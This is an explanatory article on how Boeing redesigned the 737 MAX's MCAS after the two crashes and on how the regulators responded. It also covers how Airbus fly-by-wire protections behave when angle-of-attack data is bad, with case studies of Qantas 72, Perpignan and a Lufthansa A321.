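The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to require the same for other airliners wherever the manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned systems that would show pilots which of several problems to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

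Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directed the FAA to carry out the recommendations about other airliners and foreign regulators. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how the system works and how it can fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS.

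In August 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on system safety, adopting changes an advisory group had proposed more than twenty years earlier. JATR had urged the agency to hurry, calling the old guidance "geriatric". Under the revised rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, and the aircraft must give the crew the information they need to act in time. The accompanying guidance allows a manufacturer to assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can do so in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks.

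The rule sensibly does not specify a response time in seconds, because the time depends on the failure and on what else is happening in the cockpit. However, the ban on single failures applies only to outcomes the manufacturer has ranked as catastrophic. A manufacturer that wrongly expects pilots to recover could rank a dangerous failure as major and rely on one sensor, unless the FAA challenges the evidence for that expectation.

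## How MCAS was redesigned

The FAA told Boeing to revise MCAS soon after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's first efforts dealt mainly with when MCAS activated and reset. Further testing and review led the FAA to examine the whole Speed Trim System, of which MCAS is a part. The FAA also set a stricter requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, a safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

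Boeing kept MCAS because the MAX does not meet the handling rules without it and the company proposed no comparable system. When the sensors work and the pilot does not trim, the revised version still activates at the same angles of attack and moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. The software that the FAA approved in November 2020 works roughly like this:

```
After the flaps come up:

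1. Compare the two angle of attack readings. If they differ by
   more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, switch off MCAS and
   Speed Trim for the rest of the flight.

2. Otherwise take the median of the left reading, the right
   reading and the previous median.

3. If the autopilot is off and this value rises through the
   threshold, move the stabilizer nose-down, by at most
   2.5 degrees in total. Pause while a pilot trims.

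4. If the stabilizer gets too far from its position at the first
   activation, switch off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of
   the flight.

5. When the value falls well below the threshold, reverse the
   nose-down trim added since the pilot last trimmed, and reset.
```

### Comparing the two sensors

The original MCAS could move the stabilizer in response to a false reading from one sensor. Each flight control computer now receives both sensors' readings, and a *split-vane monitor* compares them once the flaps are up. Two working vanes rarely agree exactly, because the sensors have tolerances and the airflow can briefly differ between the two sides of the nose. Boeing therefore set the allowed difference at 5.5 degrees.

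When the monitor switches MCAS off, the pilots get a general caution and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light, which stays on for the rest of the flight. They do not have to respond. The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX, but it still appears only when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A 7-degree disagreement would therefore shut off MCAS without producing that message.

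### The middle-value rule

A sensor can also oscillate by a few degrees, too little for the split-vane monitor to catch. Such a reading might cross the activation threshold again and again. The middle-value rule reduces this risk:

α_out = median(α_left, α_right, α_previous)

where α_previous is the rule's own last output, which starts at zero. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 4 degrees while the right one swings between 2 and 6:

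| Step | Left | Right | Previous output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The output settles at 4 degrees and does not follow the swings. The third number comes only from earlier readings, so this method differs from the voting among three sensors used on Airbus aircraft.

The rule also affects when MCAS activates and resets. When the angle of attack is rising, the median follows the lower of the two sensor readings, so it passes the activation threshold only after both readings have. This requirement suits MCAS because it is a handling aid. When the angle is falling, the median follows the higher reading, so MCAS resets only after both readings have dropped.

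### One activation for each high angle of attack

Pressing the trim switches no longer resets MCAS. The system can activate again only after the angle of attack has dropped well below the threshold and then risen back above it.

Pilots can still interrupt MCAS by trimming. If the angle of attack is still high and increasing when they release the switches, MCAS may continue, but only with what remains of the original command. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer 1.5 degrees nose-down, the pilot trims 1 degree back, and MCAS then adds 0.5 degrees, it has used 2 of its 2.5 degrees. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses only the last 0.5 degrees, because the pilot's trim input sets a new reference position.

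Pulling back on the column still does not stop an MCAS command, so the revised MCAS can move the stabilizer against the pilot's input, though not repeatedly.

### A limit on stabilizer movement

Unlike the original, the new software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabilizer moves too far from that position, MCAS and Speed Trim shut off for the rest of the flight.

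Boeing chose the limit so that pilots could keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without the trim switches or the cutout switches. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA expects the one-activation rule to prevent a build-up, so the limit should take effect only if that rule fails.

### Two computers checking each other

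While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely flight control computer fault that could also cause a runaway stabilizer. If a single chip failed, the computer might issue a false trim command, and the pilots would have had to react to it in time.

Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, the computer that found the difference blocks the other's commands and takes over Speed Trim and MCAS. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in that second. The standby computer uses the same input data as the active one, so this check can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor.

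The review also found that damage to one bundle of wires could have caused a stabilizer runaway without any computer fault. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 areas of the aircraft to comply with a 2007 rule on wire separation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had conducted its own review, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) treats the wiring as a failure of the original certification.

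### Replaying the Lion Air fault

On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor read 21 degrees too high from the start. The revised MCAS would have changed nothing in the first two minutes. The captain's stick shaker would still have started at liftoff, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings would still have disagreed. The pilots would probably have seen the AOA DISAGREE alert as well.

The original MCAS first activated when the flaps finished retracting. At that point in the revised version, the computer does not use the readings because they differ by almost four times the permitted amount, and it switches MCAS off after the set time. As a second safeguard, MCAS now activates only if the angle of attack rises through the threshold after the flaps are up, and the false reading was already above it.

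The stabilizer would therefore have stayed where the pilots put it, and none of the 27 automatic nose-down commands recorded with the flaps up would have occurred. The crew would still have had to deal with a shaking, heavy control column and an airspeed problem. On the Ethiopian flight the sensors were almost 60 degrees apart, so the redesigned MCAS would not have moved the stabilizer there either.

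### One failed sensor, or two wrong ones

If a sensor's circuit breaks, the aircraft marks the reading invalid, which leaves the computers with one usable sensor. MCAS keeps working on that sensor alone, without the split-vane monitor or the middle-value rule. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light shows the fault when the pilots check their caution lights before descent.

This brings back the single-sensor dependence that the redesign was supposed to remove, though only after a failure. The FAA accepted it because it preserves MCAS and because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. KNKT's rough rate of one sensor failure per million hours gives an idea of the odds. If each sensor fails at that rate, the chance that both fail on a two-hour flight is

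(2 × 1/1,000,000)² = 1 in 250 billion

This assumes that the failures have nothing to do with each other, which bad weather or a shared maintenance error could make untrue.

If the remaining sensor went wrong, MCAS could give one command of up to 2.5 degrees, which is about the mistrim that the Ethiopian crew struggled to hold against. But with the revised MCAS, a pilot could hold the trim switch until the control force was gone, and MCAS would not undo the correction.

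The hardest case for the new logic is two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. If a repair shop introduced the same 21-degree error into both, their readings would match, so the split-vane monitor would detect no disagreement and the median would be 21 degrees too high. The AOA DISAGREE alert would not appear, and the two airspeed displays could be wrong in the same way without triggering IAS DISAGREE.

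If both sensors read too high from takeoff, MCAS would probably not activate, because the readings would already be above the threshold when the flaps came up. If both sensors went wrong later, their readings could rise through the threshold together and trigger one command. The pilots could counter it with trim, and it would not repeat unless the readings fell below the threshold and rose through it again. If ice froze both sensor vanes at a normal angle, MCAS would not activate even if the plane were approaching a stall.

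### Shutting off instead of choosing a sensor

When two valid angle-of-attack readings disagree, the 2020 software disables MCAS. Boeing could have designed it to use the lower reading or check both against airspeed, but if the software had selected the wrong reading, MCAS would have kept running on bad data. When a sensor fails electrically, its invalid signal identifies it as faulty, so MCAS can safely ignore that sensor and keep operating.

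The drawback is that pilots lose both MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The same sensor fault can at the same time corrupt the airspeed readings and set off the stick shaker, a stall warning, when no stall is near. A pilot who has learned to ignore the stick shaker would have fewer cues if a real stall approached.

EASA's flight tests suggest that losing MCAS is acceptable. They confirmed that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules, but also that the plane remains stable without the system and can continue to a safe landing. Since a false activation can be deadly, shutting MCAS off is the better choice.

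### New checklists, training and sensor tests

Boeing added or revised eight procedures in the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist now covers trim movement that is continuous *or* inappropriate for the flight conditions, which describes MCAS much better than the old wording. Pilots must memorise steps to control pitch with the column and speed with the thrust levers, and to use electric trim to reduce the column force. The checklist notes that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn. Leaving thrust high and trimming too little were two of the main problems on the Ethiopian flight.

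The AOA DISAGREE checklist used to contain only a caution. It now directs pilots to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which Boeing changed so that pilots can find a reliable airspeed without looking up pitch and thrust tables.

The FAA required every US airline pilot to complete special training before flying the MAX again. EASA required practical exercises on stabilizer trim, runaway stabilizer, MCAS and the flight control computers, unreliable airspeed, and handling several alerts at once.

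The regulators also dealt with the faulty repair behind the Lion Air crash. Collins Aerospace added an independent final check to the sensor's repair manual to catch constant errors like the one on the Lion Air aircraft. Before returning a MAX to service, airlines had to test both of its sensors with a fixture that holds the vane at known angles, equipment the mechanic in Denpasar had not had.

### What Europe and Canada required

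During the original certification, EASA had not been adequately told that MCAS was new or critical, so it started its own review from basic principles. It approved the MAX's return to service in January 2021.

A false angle-of-attack reading would eventually lead pilots to the Airspeed Unreliable procedure, and EASA found in simulator tests that the old version gave them too much to do. EASA therefore allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, but the FAA did not accept this as an emergency procedure. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Canada's regulator required a proper switch because the noise and shaking affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely.

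EASA added some operating limits too. It banned the MAX from a type of approach that requires very precise navigation, because simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could cope with bad air data. It also recalculated the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in half a second, the same sort of optimistic assumption that had made MCAS look safe. EASA did not think Boeing had justified this and used one second instead.

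Most importantly, Boeing also agreed to develop a system to provide better angle-of-attack data, first for the MAX 10, the largest version, and then for MAX aircraft already in service. EASA noted that successive versions of the 737 had depended increasingly on this data, while still relying heavily on the crew to manage the failure of one sensor.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

According to Boeing, the improved angle-of-attack system still has two vanes but adds five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should at a given point in the flight. It is often described as a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which could wrongly suggest a third source of measurements.

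One monitor checks that a vane turns briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up during takeoff, then reads close to zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. Another checks for signs of a bird strike, in which the reading jumps to a very high value and the vane's heater loses its current. If a vane fails one of these tests, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value before other systems can use it. An AOA FAIL message then shows the pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault.

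Both accident sensors should have failed these tests. The Lion Air sensor would have read more than 20 degrees when the aircraft's speed called for a value near zero. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the reading jumped to 74.5 degrees as the heater failed, which is almost exactly the pattern the bird-strike monitor is designed to detect.

The new system can identify which sensor is wrong, which the 2020 software did not try to do. It checks each vane against expected behaviour as well as against the other vane, so it should also help when both have the same error. Because it stops bad data earlier, it can prevent false airspeed and altitude readings as well as unwanted MCAS commands. If a bad reading still gets through, pilots can pull a new switch to turn off the stick shaker.

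Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 NG and MAX flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is good evidence, but it comes from the system's designers and covers only failures that have already happened. It also does not show how often the monitors would reject a healthy sensor.

### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the retrofit deadlines

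Boeing's two remaining MAX models needed these changes and several others before they could be certified. The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026. FAA (2026) lists new flight control software, changes to the crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system among the conditions for its approval.

The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 certification reform act. It is also the first MAX with the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing still needs approval elsewhere, which it hopes to get soon (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"*).

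The American approval also began the period for upgrading the rest of the fleet. The 2020 act had set a deadline for modern cockpit alerts that neither model could meet. Congress waived the deadline for them in December 2022 but required Boeing's planned safety improvements on other MAX aircraft too, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines, counted from the MAX 10's certification. From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any new MAX without the enhanced system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. From 20 October 2029, airlines may not fly an older MAX without them. According to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, Boeing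 must pay for the changes, and airlines should expect instructions for installing the hardware.

Some aircraft may therefore fly with only the 2020 changes until almost nine years after the MAX returned to service. Regulators accepted the delay because they considered the aircraft already safe. EASA classed the enhanced system as a long-term improvement rather than a fix for an unsafe condition. That is reasonable for MCAS, but until an aircraft is retrofitted, one bad vane can still cause a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings just after takeoff.

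### Objections that remain

Bergstra and Burgess's argument for a third sensor, which would keep MCAS working after one failed, still has some merit. Regulators answer that the MAX can fly safely without MCAS, so keeping it available matters little. This is a good answer for MCAS but a weaker one for the airspeed and altitude displays, which pilots need on every flight. The enhanced system is meant to protect those displays too, but its success will depend largely on how well its monitors work in service.

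EASA's criticism of the cockpit alerts is harder to answer. The 737 uses separate lights and messages for separate systems, a design that dates from its early history. Certification rules allowed Boeing to keep this design on the MAX instead of fitting a modern central system, and EASA's tests found several weaknesses in it. Pilots still have to work out for themselves how several alerts are related, which was a large part of the trouble on the accident flights.

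EASA replies that the 737 NG's long service record does not suggest that the alerts make the aircraft unsafe. It also added more structured procedures for dealing with the alerts and had Boeing agree to a full study of how crews use them. The service record is reassuring about ordinary faults but less reassuring about rare combinations of faults, and the original MCAS had made one such combination fatal.

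EASA also questioned Boeing's safety assessments more generally, writing that its concerns about MCAS's development "were not an isolated case". When EASA pilots tried several combinations of failures in a simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing's assessment process had also largely neglected human factors. EASA found no unsafe condition in these tests, but it had Boeing agree to improve its methods and planned to check the improvements before approving the MAX 10.

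## Airbus hard limits and how they fail on bad data

MCAS was a single automatic function added to conventional controls. On an Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's commands throughout the flight and do not carry out any that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope. According to Airbus, it introduced these hard limits on the A320 in 1988 and has included them on all its new aircraft since. The limits depend on angle-of-attack data, so Airbus fits three sensors and the computers compare their readings. This works well when one sensor fails, but it can make things worse when two fail in the same way.

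### What the sidestick commands

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat that springs back to the centre. *Normal law* is the control law for an aircraft whose systems are working. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* (2022) explains that in normal law, pulling the stick commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle, and that the same pull gives the same load factor at any speed. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, so an aircraft in level flight stays level and a climbing one keeps climbing.

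Load factor is only part of what the computers control. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, give the original form of the full quantity, known as C* ("C-star"):

C* = Δn_z + (V_co ÷ g) × q

where Δn_z is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is how fast the nose is pitching, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V_co is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at speed V, the second term is V_co ÷ V times as large as the first. It counts double at 120 knots and half at 480, so the pilot mainly controls pitch rate at low speed and load factor at high speed. Airbus uses a modified version in which the weight on pitch rate changes with airspeed.

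An Airbus pilot does not normally trim. When the elevators have been deflected for a while, the computers move the stabilizer to take over the load. The crews of both MAX accident flights had to trim to remove a heavy control force, which an Airbus pilot in normal law never has to do.

This convenience removes a natural warning of low speed. A conventional aircraft that slows below its trimmed speed drops its nose, and the pilot has to pull back to hold it up. An Airbus with the stick centred holds its path while its speed drifts, unless the pilot or the automatic thrust control corrects it. US certification rules require that a pilot have to pull to fly slower than the trimmed speed, and Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that the C* law does not comply. Airbus used the protections at the edges of the envelope to show an equivalent level of safety. Like MCAS, these protections exist partly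 because of a certification rule about how the controls should feel.

### The limits and their values

These are the main limits in normal law, apart from angle of attack. The pitch and bank values come from SKYbrary's description of the A330, and other Airbus types are similar.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats in; +2 g to 0 g with them out |
| Pitch attitude | 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down |
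| Bank | 67 degrees with the stick held fully over |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed, which is 330 knots or Mach 0.86 on the A330 |

The load factor limits match the loads that certification rules require an airliner's structure to bear. The bank limit follows from them. In a level turn at bank angle φ,

load factor = 1 ÷ cos φ

and 1 ÷ cos 67° ≈ 2.6, so 67 degrees is about the steepest level turn that the structural limit allows. If the pilot releases the stick in a steep turn, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees, where the load factor is only about 1.2.

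The speed limit works differently because ignoring a pilot's command isn't enough to stop an aircraft from accelerating in a dive. When the speed passes the maximum, the computers add a steady nose-up command and reduce how far the pilot can push the nose down. They also disconnect the autopilot, limit bank to 45 degrees and level the wings if the pilot lets go. This is a clear case of automation overruling a pilot, since the nose still comes up if the pilot keeps pushing forward.

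### Alpha-prot, alpha-floor and alpha-max

Angle-of-attack protection takes priority over all the other protections. It has three thresholds, which an aircraft reaches in order if it slows down while the pilot tries to hold altitude.

At *alpha-prot*, the stick changes its meaning. It now commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and the computers move the elevators until the measured angle matches. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe the command as proportional to stick deflection, which gives

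α_command = α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot)

where s is 0 with the stick centred and 1 with it fully back. A pilot who lets go gets alpha-prot. The computers also store the stabilizer's position at this point and do not trim any further nose-up, so the pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower.

At *alpha-floor*, the automatic thrust system applies full take-off thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers.

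*Alpha-max* is the highest angle of attack that the pilot can command with the stick fully back. It is generally a little below the angle at which the wing gives its maximum lift, so the aircraft should not stall even if the pilot holds the stick there.

Alpha-prot and alpha-max both fall as Mach number rises, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle of attack. An aircraft climbing normally can therefore get closer to alpha-prot even if its angle of attack stays the same. The autopilot disconnects only at one degree above alpha-prot.

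BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes a case in which the protection worked as intended. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice the aircraft losing speed. The protection activated, and the flight ended without injury or damage.

### Airbus's case for hard limits

Suppose a ground proximity warning sounds and the pilot sees a hillside ahead. In a conventional airliner, the pilot has to pull hard enough to clear it but not so hard as to stall, using the stick shaker as a guide. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once. The computers first hold the load factor at its limit. As the aircraft slows, they hold the angle of attack at alpha-max, and alpha-floor adds thrust. The pilot gets nearly all the performance the wing can give without having to judge its limits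 by feel.

Airbus says its protections are meant to give pilots the most performance and control while reducing the risk that they lose control of the aircraft or overstress it. It also credits them with much of the fall in loss-of-control accidents, though newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways. Boeing's soft limits give similar warnings but let a determined pilot exceed them.

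The argument for hard limits is strong for emergencies in which the data are right and the pilot is under pressure. It is weaker when the pilot believes the aircraft is wrong, because pulling harder cannot override the limits. Airbus answers that the protections stay available after any single system failure, though some combinations of failures can remove them. That answer addresses only the loss of a protection. It is worse for the pilot when a protection is fully available but acting on false data.

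### How the computers compare three sensors

The A320 family has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch in normal law. They receive three angles of attack, each from its own vane and its own air data reference (ADR), the part of an ADIRU that handles air data. BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's accident investigation bureau on the Lufthansa incident of 2014, sets out how the ELACs used them at that time:

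```
1. Calculate the mean of the three angles of attack.

2. If one angle is too far from the mean, reject the ADR
   that supplied it.

3. As long as ADR 1 and ADR 2 are both accepted, use only
   their angles for the control laws.
```

The third sensor served mainly to settle disagreements between the first two and to replace one if it was rejected. While the flight computers accepted the first two, the third sensor's reading had no direct effect on the elevators.

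Some arithmetic shows whom the referee would side with. If two sensors read a and the other reads x, then

mean = (2a + x) ÷ 3

distance of x from the mean = ⅔ × |x − a|

distance of each a from the mean = ⅓ × |x − a|

When two of the three sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the mean as they are, so it reaches the rejection threshold first. That is the right result if only one sensor has failed. But if two have failed at the same angle, the computers reject the only good one, and a larger error makes that rejection more certain.

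### When the hard limits disappear

If the computers lose too much data or equipment, they switch to a simpler control law. SKYbrary describes two versions of *alternate law* on the A330, followed by *direct law*, in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick.

| Limit | Normal law | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
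| Bank | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pitch attitude | Yes | No | No | No |
| Angle of attack | Yes | Reduced | Reduced or lost | No |
| Speed | Yes | Reduced | Reduced or lost | No |

In alternate law, the aircraft can stall because the angle-of-attack limit is gone. The pilot instead gets a spoken stall warning and, in some cases, a nose-down tendency at low airspeed. Direct law also ends automatic trimming. If all the computers temporarily lose power, the crew can keep the aircraft roughly level with the rudder pedals and the trim wheel.

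The change of law is safe only if the pilots can fly without the limits. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 crossing the Atlantic. The computers correctly stopped relying on the bad data, but the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law without angle-of-attack protection. This left a startled crew with an aircraft that could now stall. According to Niedermeier and Lambregts, the co-pilot held the nose up for long periods, and the crew ignored the stall warning. Automatic trim was still working and followed the nose-up commands until the stabilizer reached its stop. The aircraft fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

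A crew can also deliberately force the change to alternate law by switching off two of the three ADRs, because the computers can then no longer compare readings. This is the nearest Airbus equivalent of the 737's cutout switches, and the pilots lose less by using it because automatic trim can keep working. But it is harder to think of, because Airbus provides no switch labelled for turning off the protections, and pilots have no obvious reason to expect a button for an air data unit to stop the nose from dropping.

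### Qantas Flight 72: false data in short bursts

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its normal data. Two minutes later, the flight control computers suddenly pitched the aircraft nose-down.

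The nose reached about 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

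Only one source of data was wrong, which is exactly the failure that three sensors should handle. The A330's computers had a filter for it:

```
1. If all three angles of attack agree, use the average of
   angle 1 and angle 2.

2. If angle 1 or angle 2 departs sharply from the other two,
   use a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

3. Then go back to the current data.
```

A single spike would have passed while the computers were using the remembered value. On Flight 72, one spike arrived 1.2 seconds after another, just as the computers returned to current data, so they used it in the calculation. Averaging gave little protection, because if one angle reads 50 degrees and the other 2, the average is 26, far above the angle at which any airliner can fly. The computers responded as they would to an imminent stall.

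The ATSB found that the ADIRU had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so a number unrelated to angle of attack could be sent as angle of attack. The unit marked these air data as valid, and its self-tests did not check for this kind of fault. The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem. The investigators considered software errors, interference and a high-energy particle hitting a chip, but could not establish what started the fault. They had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike.

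The ATSB classed the design limitation as hazardous rather than catastrophic because it thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The failure had happened once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which is within the limit of 1 in 10 million for a hazardous failure. This classification seems fair for the aircraft, though it is less reassuring for passengers. A false elevator command ends when the bad data end and leaves the aircraft in trim, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer, which then stayed in its new position.

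Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the filter, and the ADIRU's manufacturer agreed to improve the unit's self-tests. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulation and testing in the early 1990s had not revealed the gap in the original filter. Its developers had not fully considered the effect of frequent spikes from one unit.

### Two frozen vanes over Perpignan

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before its return from a lease. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two of the angle-of-attack sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier. The water froze at about 32,000 feet and held both sensors' vanes still.

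The computers rejected the good sensor and used the two frozen ones. Near the end of the flight, the crew deliberately slowed down at low altitude to check that the angle-of-attack protection would activate. It did not, because the frozen vanes still showed the low angle of cruising flight. The protection also limits nose-up trim, so without it the automatic system kept trimming until the stabilizer reached its nose-up stop.

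When the aircraft stalled, the controls reverted to direct law, which ended automatic trimming. The pilots applied take-off thrust and pushed the stick fully forward. Niedermeier and Lambregts report that the nose still rose from 8 degrees to 58 because the elevators could not overcome the combined effect of the stabilizer and the thrust. The display showed a message to trim manually, but the pilots never did.

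This accident was nearly the reverse of the Ethiopian one, with the stabilizer too far nose-up instead of nose-down. The crew's conduct explains much of it, because they chose to rely on a protection at low altitude without a proper test plan. But even with three sensors, they had no sign that two were stuck.

### The Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao

Frozen vanes can also activate the protection when it isn't needed. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao, Spain, in the rain. Two of its vanes froze as it climbed through about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35°C. According to BFU's data, sensor 1 was stuck at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 4.6. Airbus's analysis puts the angle the computers used at about 4.5.

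These angles were normal for the climb, so at first the frozen vanes' readings were close enough to the good one's. But as the aircraft's Mach number rose, alpha-prot fell toward the false reading. The pilots saw the low-speed band on the airspeed display growing unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, then disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the nose down.

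Both reactions were sensible but made matters worse. Accelerating raised the Mach number further. Disconnecting the autopilot removed the one-degree margin, which lowered the protection's activation threshold from 5.2 degrees to 4.2. The protection activated at once, and the nose began to drop.

A frozen vane breaks the loop on which the protection depends. Normally, the nose-down command lowers the angle of attack, the sensor measures the change and the command stops. Here the measured angle could not change. In the simplified law given earlier, the command would stop only if the pilot's stick asked for exactly the frozen angle:

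α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot) = 4.5

At Mach 0.675, alpha-prot was 4.2 degrees and alpha-max 5.8, so

s = (4.5 − 4.2) ÷ (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth of full back stick. The formula leaves out the aircraft's dynamics, and the real event was harsher. The co-pilot increased the pull over 15 seconds to three-quarters of full travel, and the nose still went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below. Part of the reason is probably that both thresholds kept falling as the aircraft sped up.

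With the aircraft descending at 4,000 feet per minute, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet. The BFU's report is clear that full back stick stopped the descent, although some accounts suggest it did not. The pull could not end the false command, so the commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds back for almost an hour to stay level.

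The aircraft had come close to a point where pulling back on the stick would not have worked. If it had flown fast enough for alpha-max to fall below the frozen 4.5 degrees, no stick position could have commanded an angle that high. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes the regulator's warning that in the worst case, even full back stick cannot stop the nose-down pitch.

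The crew searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They worked out the rest with the airline's technicians by text message:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:03:52 | Co-pilot disconnects the autopilot; the nose drops |
| 08:04:54 | Computers reject the good sensor |
| 08:05:20 | Aircraft level at 27,000 feet |
| 08:11 | Aircraft automatically sends all three angles of attack to the technicians |
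| 08:24 | Crew asks the technicians for help |
| 08:36 | Crew switches off ADR 3, sees no change and switches it back on |
| 08:52 | Technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 are frozen |
| 08:59 | Crew switches off ADR 2; the aircraft changes to alternate law |

The two frozen sensors outvoted sensor 3, the good one, a minute after the upset began, because the dive lowered the true angle of attack and only sensor 3 measured the change. The false command came before that vote, and the ELACs were already ignoring sensor 3's value. The vote then removed the last evidence that the other two sensors were wrong.

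The aircraft's fault message wrongly named sensor 3, so the crew and the technicians first tried switching off ADR 3, which the computers had already rejected. Once ADR 2 was off as well, the ELACs had only one source left and disabled the protection. The commander could then let go of the stick, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The crew flew on for almost an hour and landed safely.

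The A321 crew had altitude, time and people to ask, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had only minutes and were close to the ground. The A321's protection was also easier to counter than MCAS, because a steady pull was enough to hold it off and its effect did not build up.

### What a third sensor is worth

With the third sensor that Bergstra and Burgess wanted for MCAS, the two correct sensors would have outvoted the faulty one in both MAX accidents. But as the frozen vanes show, a majority vote is reliable only if the sensors fail independently.

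Three sensors make three pairs that could fail together. At KNKT's rough rate of one failure per million hours, the chance of two independent failures in the same hour is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 1 in 330 billion

Now suppose that 1 failure in 100 has a cause that also affects a second sensor, such as trapped water:

3 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 33 million

The shared cause makes a double failure about 10,000 times more likely. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, but even at 1 in 10,000, shared causes would account for almost all double failures. A fourth identical vane would help less than a check that does not depend on vanes, or one that detects when a vane has stopped moving.

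### What Airbus and the regulators changed

Before the Lufthansa incident, EASA (2012) had issued an emergency directive on blocked vanes for the A320 family, with a procedure called "AOA Blocked". In December 2014, a month after the incident, Airbus published a new procedure for false activation of the protection, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. Under this procedure, pilots switch off two of the three ADRs so that the aircraft changes to alternate law. Airbus and EASA did the same for the A330 and A340.

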